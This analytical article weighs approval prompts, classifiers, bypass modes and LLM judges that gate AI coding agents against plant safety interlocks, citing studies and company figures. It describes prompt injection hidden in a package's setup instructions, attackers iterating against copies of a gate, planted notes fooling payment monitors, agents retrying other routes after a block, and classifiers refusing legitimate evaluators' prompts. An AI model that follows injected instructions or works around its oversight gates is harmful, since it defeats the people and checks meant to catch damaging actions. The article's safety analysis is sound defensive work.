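If an agent attempted one dangerous command a month, about ten a year would get past the testers and one or two would get past the classifier. But an agent that stops less often may also attempt more such commands. Attempts would have to rise nearly eightfold to cancel the gain from the lower miss rate. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions, but that doesn't mean it does nine times as much work. According to Anthropic, team and enterprise users who adopted auto mode submit about 25 per cent more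 sets of code changes, which suggests a much smaller increase in the amount of work.

Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this by running 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Claude models in bypass mode, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, and the test is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. The results are more informative about OpenAI's reviewer. Attacks on a GPT-5.6 model in Codex succeeded 19 per cent of the time with full access and 5.8 per cent of the time with the reviewer on.

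In Willison's example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, using a tool that actually steals data. The command looks like ordinary set-up work, so a person who saw it in a prompt would have as much trouble recognizing the theft as the classifier would. They would refuse it only by luck or after inspecting the tool. Willison prefers to keep sensitive data and powerful tools out of the agent's reach altogether.

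### An independent experiment with ordinary users

The most direct independent test gives a much better picture of human review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, such as booking an airport ride. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

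| | Approve every action | A model decides or asks | User's own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and there were only 18 of them, too few for anyone to tire. More than a third of the actions deserved refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one such prompt in a whole session. The cry-wolf experiments found that people respond less when few warnings are true, and approval prompts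 may have the same effect when the actions are almost always harmless.

Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so the cause of the gap is unknown. The actions also differed, since whether to buy a lounge pass is partly a matter of taste, but a destructive command is dangerous whatever the user prefers.

Yan's data also show that an approval rate reveals little about how well people catch harmful actions. Participants who decided every action allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones. If they took the same care when only one action in 1,000 was overreaching, they would approve about 94 per cent of all prompts and still refuse six in ten of the overreaching actions.

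In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. Users approved those seven 46 per cent of the time. A classifier that only asks the user works like an alarm, so it protects no better than the person who answers. Claude Code's classifier instead returns a refusal to the agent, which is one reason it could block 89 per cent in the other study.

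The third group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and users chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Users had approved 133 of them when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the third, which had the weakest protection.

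The gap between standing rules and case-by-case approval was statistically reliable, but the one between standing rules and the model was not. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the third group, so the allocation wasn't fully random. Participants had no real money or messages at stake.

### What developers report about themselves

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

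| Response to permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |

Salerno and colleagues recruited survey respondents through contacts and social media, and the answers describe what people think they do. The researchers suspect that more than a third have become less careful. Even so, the survey suggests that many developers still pay attention selectively, saving their effort for requests that look risky. This works only if dangerous requests look different from routine ones.

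Approval is only one way people supervise agents. In the survey, 69.2 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 73.9 per cent manually review its changes. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports a similar pattern from an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. A developer can let a file edit pass and check it later, but a later check doesn't help with an action that can't be undone, such as sending a password to a stranger.

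### When more prompts give less protection

If a reviewer's attention declines with each prompt, asking for approval of more actions can let more dangerous ones through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this result with a model of a reviewer who tires, but it did not test real people.

The testers' figures can illustrate this. Suppose a session has 100 actions, one of them dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. The first guard prompts the user about all 100. If the user catches 17 per cent of dangerous actions in the first half and 5 per cent in the second, the average is 11 per cent. The second guard prompts the user about only the ten actions it rates riskiest, and these include the dangerous one 90 per cent of the time. Its user is still fresh and catches 17 per cent of the dangerous actions shown, so the total is 0.9 × 17, or about 15 per cent. The second guard leads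 to more dangerous actions being caught with a tenth of the prompts, but both totals are low, so fewer prompts alone would not make the user a reliable gate.

The content of a prompt also matters. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Users get more information when they review file changes or a whole plan.

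*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed the command but not its effect on files. Some cases involved both.

These reports include only sessions that ended badly, so they have the same gap as the accident record for interlocks. Automatic approval featured in 28 per cent of them, but that doesn't show that it raises the risk. If about a quarter of all sessions ran without prompts, as Anthropic reports for Claude Code, we would expect a figure close to 28 per cent even if automatic approval had no effect.

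### Other companies' agents

OpenAI and Cursor describe the same behaviour among their users. Trębacz and colleagues report that some Codex users switch to Full Access, which removes the sandbox's restrictions. Inside OpenAI, a "sizable minority" of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", the same kind of broad rule that Claude Code users write. Neither company's account includes the share of prompts that people approve or a test of whether they notice a dangerous one.

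Both companies have responded by asking users for approval less often. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The automatic reviewer instead approves 713 and denies seven. After four of the denials the agent finds another way, so only three reach a person.

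At Cursor, about 7 per cent of chats with automatic review have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak mention that some business customers previously had about 40 per cent of actions blocked. Cursor has made automatic review the default for new users.

### From asking by default to checking automatically

Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in steps during 2026. Its documentation identifies the version that extended auto mode to every plan, and a beginner's guide, *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), dates that update to 25 September. *Claude Code v2.1.337* (oaoage, 2026) describes the latest change.

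| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Anthropic introduces auto mode as an option |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 September | Version 2.1.283 makes it the default on every plan, for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that it will become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week |
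| 4 December | A run without a user present now ends in an error if auto mode can't check an action |

Sessions still start with manual approval if auto mode doesn't support the model or if the organisation uses Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. Runs without a user present also start this way unless someone chooses otherwise. Nobody can answer a prompt in these runs, so Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program has allowed it.

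The new default also restores checks that users had removed. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so the commands they covered go to the classifier. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

People who had made bypass mode their default keep it after the August change, although Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. Anthropic's bypass figures predate the change, and it has not published newer ones that would show how many of these users have accepted the classifier.

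## Where the comparison between plants and AI agents holds and where it fails

The interlock arithmetic applies to an AI agent only if there is a safe state to stop in, false stops all do roughly the same amount of harm, the gates' failure rates are known, and the gates fail independently. Plants meet these conditions imperfectly, and agents often fail to meet at least one.

### Is it safe to stop?

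Cutting the fuel makes a fired heater safe. Blocking an agent's action is often just as safe, because an unsent email or an undeleted file leaves things as they were. But stopping an agent halfway through a job can cause harm, for example by losing customer records that the agent has deleted from one database but not yet written to another. Chemical plants that must finish a reaction once it has begun have the same problem.

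In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent steering a car towards an obstacle at speed, where refusing to act causes the crash. They trained a small language model, ReGuard, to predict whether an action would lead to a situation with no safe way out, and to replace such an action with a safer one. It learned from simulated outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, rather than from labels on text.

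When ReGuard chose every action in a simple driving simulation, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs. The figure was 85.2 per cent for a version with full knowledge of the simulated world and 39.5 per cent for GPT-5, which was prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning.

Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a guardrail that could only stop the agent. The stop-only guardrail had the fewest crashes only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, whereas a real car can't stop instantly. Agents completed no more runs with it than with no guardrail. Adding a separate recovery policy barely helped, because the guardrail checked only one step ahead and often detected danger too late for the car to steer away. A plant interlock has the same constraint, because it must detect a fault and act within the process safety time.

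The method also worked when the model could only give advice. With ReGuard's warnings, a simulated driver's success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. But training requires a fixed definition of failure and a simulator that reliably reports harm. A collision is easier to define than every harmful change to a company's files. ReGuard also overestimated its ability to recover, flagging only 56 per cent of the actions it could not make safe.

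### What a false stop costs

The plant examples assumed that each false trip stopped production for 24 hours. A false block in Claude Code usually leads to just one retry, which changes the break-even point for a gate. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a gate blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and misses 17 per cent of dangerous ones, as Anthropic's classifier did. In 1,000 actions, it causes about four false blocks and prevents 0.83 dangerous actions on average. If a retry takes a minute, the gate saves time overall when a dangerous action would set work back by more than about five minutes. If every false block ended a two-hour session, the threshold would be nearly ten hours.

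Unlike a valve, an AI agent may try another route after it is blocked. This can let it finish a harmless task, but it can also let a harmful action through.

People want to bypass gates even when each stop is easy to clear, as the popularity of Claude Code's bypass mode shows. They presumably react to the total interruption, so a gate that is easy to satisfy once can still be unbearable if it fires every few minutes.

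### Failure rates outside the test

An engineer can expect a valve's handbook failure rate to be roughly right for a similar valve. An AI gate's error rate depends much more on what it is checking. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 fixed rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions. The rules missed about 6 per cent of dangerous actions in two collections that their developers had used to tune or patch them. They missed 53 per cent in a third collection, which covered cloud services and other areas that the rules did not target.

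The judges' rates also changed with the test conditions. A judge recorded as the same version of Claude Sonnet flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one run and 76 in another. In 50 of the 112 batches in a separate run, the service used a different model from the one Yang had requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was the model name in the log. In a plant, replacing a sensor with a different model would normally leave a maintenance record.

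Attackers are a bigger departure from the plant model. A PFD is an average over demands that aren't chosen to exploit the protection's weak points, such as pressure surges that occur whether or not the relief valve is stuck. An attacker can try variations of an attack on a copy of the gate until one gets through, then use only that one. The gate's average miss rate is then a poor guide to the chance that the attack succeeds. Yang's tests included no such attacker.

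An attacker can also cause false stops. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studied language models that check an agent's payments. A planted note saying that a supplier was under investigation could make small models refuse a correct payment. If every monitor must approve, fooling one is enough to stop the payment. Spurious trip rates for plants do not account for this kind of sabotage.

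### Gates that share a model or a source

In the plant example, a second identical sensor made a missed demand 16 times less likely, even though 5 per cent of failures had a common cause. AI judges share far more of their errors. Two of Yang's judges each missed 10.5 per cent of 560 dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, about 1.1 per cent of the actions would have been missed by both judges. The actual figure was 5.2 per cent, so adding the second judge only halved the misses.

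Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(average miss rate)

The average is the geometric mean of the gates' separate miss rates. For these two judges, the formula gives ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. Across all pairs, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 layers, while the fixed rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1.

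The rules match patterns in the text without reading any model output, so they tend to miss different actions than the judges do. Yang found no detectable correlation between their errors, but this does not establish that the errors are independent. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every gate missed most cases, the overlap between a rule set's errors and a judge's was about midway between complete overlap and what independence would produce.

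Using a second judge from another company may not help much. Yang found that a DeepSeek model overlapped with the others about as much as judges from a single company did, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports the same pattern across providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap between models from one developer, so the choice of company may matter for some tasks. It also found that more accurate models overlapped more, which suggests that better judges alone won't solve the problem.

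The evidence a gate reads can matter as much as the model it uses. Zanolini built 12 monitors from four families of small models and three sources of evidence, such as an invoice or the company's own record of the supplier. Every attack that reliably got a fraudulent payment approved used one source and got past only the monitors that read it. Three good monitors that read the same forged invoice therefore offer little more protection than one.

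One alternative to requiring every gate to pass is Zanolini's rule, which executes a payment if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources. On new data, it was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments, compared with 7.4 per cent. However, one planted note left approvals from only a single source, so the rule failed its worst-case test. Adding a conventional program that compares the payment's fields, and whose checks text cannot manipulate, fixed the problem for the attacks tested.

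The method depends on having independent records to check. A payment has an order, an invoice and a bank account on file, but a request to "tidy up this folder" may have no such records.

### Rules checked by a program

A fixed rule can block an action without relying on a model's output. For example, a program can block the cancellation of an airline ticket if the passenger has already flown. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined 126 safety and security requirements for three specialised agents and found that code could enforce 74 per cent of them. Nearly all of these needed only simple checks.

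They then compared agents that had the rules only in their instructions with agents whose tools also enforced them:

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, rules not enforced | Tasks completed, not enforced | Tasks completed, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

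Enforcement reduced the violations to zero by design, because the test counted only violations that the rules block. The more informative result is that no agent completed fewer tasks under enforcement. The gains in task completion were statistically significant for the car and medical agents, but not for the airline agent, which had only 50 tasks. An earlier version of the medical agent, with more general tools, had already completed 64 per cent of tasks without enforcement, so part of the medical agent's gain may come from the choice of baseline.

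Hong and colleagues suggest that the improvement comes from the error message, which identifies the broken rule so that the agent can find a permitted way to finish. A heater gets no such benefit from a trip. These gates should also rarely stop harmless actions, because the program checks for exactly what the rule forbids. But if a badly written rule forbids a harmless action, the gate will block that action every time.

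The approach suits agents with a narrow job. Hong and colleagues examined 55 test collections for general-purpose agents and classified none as having checkable rules that applied across tasks. Code also can't easily decide whether an agent has invented a fact or whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation.

### Sending the request to a weaker model

A gate can also reduce what the system can do instead of stopping it, much as a plant might turn a heater down before tripping it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes such a design for Fable 5, released in June. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

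The weaker model is a safe state only if it can't do the harm the interlock is meant to prevent. That is plausible for designing a biological weapon, where the danger comes from exceptional ability. But switching to a weaker model wouldn't protect against deleting a database, which it can do just as well.

Falling back to a weaker model reduces the disruption from a false stop but doesn't eliminate it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. A web page or file that the model has read can also trigger the classifier, so users may not know what to change. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent organisations could not fully test the new model because it refused some of their prompts or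 passed them to the weaker one.

Users can turn off the automatic switch, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation. The setting replaces one safe response with another and doesn't bypass the classifier.

Some of the launch safeguards were invisible to users. Anthropic hid them because it could then target them more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner. Within days it apologised, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), and promised to make these fallbacks visible too. A user who doesn't know which model has answered can't correct a false reading, just as a plant operator can't without knowing that the plant is running at reduced capacity.

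### When many false stops are worth bearing

The case for strict gates rests on irreversible harms. If a harm is ten million times as bad as a false stop, blocking a type of request is worthwhile when more than one in ten million such requests would lead to that harm. The gate can therefore be worth having even if almost every stop is false.

Anthropic reasoned this way about Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. The margin also gives some protection against attackers, because a trick that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. After Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine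 coding and debugging.

Anthropic blocked almost every biology query at launch because misuse could be catastrophic. It argues in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

The same reasoning can apply to agents. The strictest settings in *Parallax* stopped all 280 test attacks, three more than the default settings, but blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. If one action in 1,000 were an attack, the strict settings would cause about 34,000 false blocks for each extra attack stopped, or roughly 560 hours of work at a minute per block. That would be too much work to protect a folder of drafts, but perhaps worthwhile for a hospital's patient records.

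This argument depends on the gate staying on, since even a very strict gate protects nothing once people bypass it. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 are harder to bypass because the company runs them itself, but a frustrated user can switch to another provider.

False stops can also do serious harm, for instance by slowing medical research or the repair of software flaws. Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests. The company says the new version still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no miss rate. A willingness to accept false stops justifies a strict gate, but it doesn't justify adding another judge that misses the same attacks, because that judge adds false stops without preventing the catastrophe.

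### Design advice and the evidence for it

Developers should measure false blocks per completed task with all gates running. At the Large Hadron Collider, a typical input had a low false-dump rate, but the machine's total losses were not apparent from that rate. In the household robot tests, false alarms per task predicted most of the lost completions. Developers should repeat the measurement when the model or the type of work changes, because Yang's error rates changed with both.

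They should also count the time that a gate spends in bypass. For plants, the effective PFD formula shows why, and the accidents at Bayer and Rotterdam show what can happen. For agents, the case rests mainly on the same arithmetic. If a quarter of sessions ran in bypass mode, dangerous commands were spread evenly, and the classifier missed 11 per cent of those it checked, then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.11, or 33 per cent, would get through. Most of that comes from the bypass, and even a perfect classifier would still let through 25 per cent. Nobody has published such a figure from real use.

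A new gate's value is what it catches that the existing gates miss. In plants, the third sensor in the 1oo3 example adds little for this reason, and field data on common causes support the calculation. Yang provides direct evidence for AI. Counting only outright blocks, Yang added various gates to each of the four possible trios of judges and totalled the missed actions that each new gate caught:

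| Gate added | Dangerous actions it misses alone | Extra catches, total for four trios |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Fixed rules with an extra set for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| A crude list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

A fourth judge added 22. The cloud rules made the rule set more accurate but added nothing to the stack, because the judges already caught the actions those rules catch.

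A check can still be useful, however, when it uses the same model as the agent it checks. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess each conversation it had just taken part in. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, Claude flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged. That figure measures agreement with an existing check. Self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, which is better evidence of its value.

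Human approval should be reserved for rare and consequential actions. Research on alarms supports making prompts rare, since people respond poorly when warnings are frequent and mostly false, and so does Anthropic's study of hired testers. There is still little evidence that people will examine a rare prompt carefully. In Yan's experiment, participants who saw about ten prompts blocked no more overreach than those who saw 18. *Parallax* needed a human decision for only one of its 280 test attacks, but the test simulated the person's answer. Even a rare prompt should therefore explain the action's effects and give the person a quick way to check them.

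People with a legitimate reason to pass a gate need a controlled way to do so. The evidence from plants is strong, because several bypasses that led to accidents began with an interlock that blocked necessary work, or seemed to. AI companies have adopted similar measures. Anthropic's auto mode has narrow exceptions, such as one for installing software packages that a project already lists, and the company runs verification programmes for biologists and security professionals. Neither field appears to have published data on whether such measures reduce bypassing. Until someone does, the safest exceptions are narrow ones that leave the other gates on, as a machine's service mode does.
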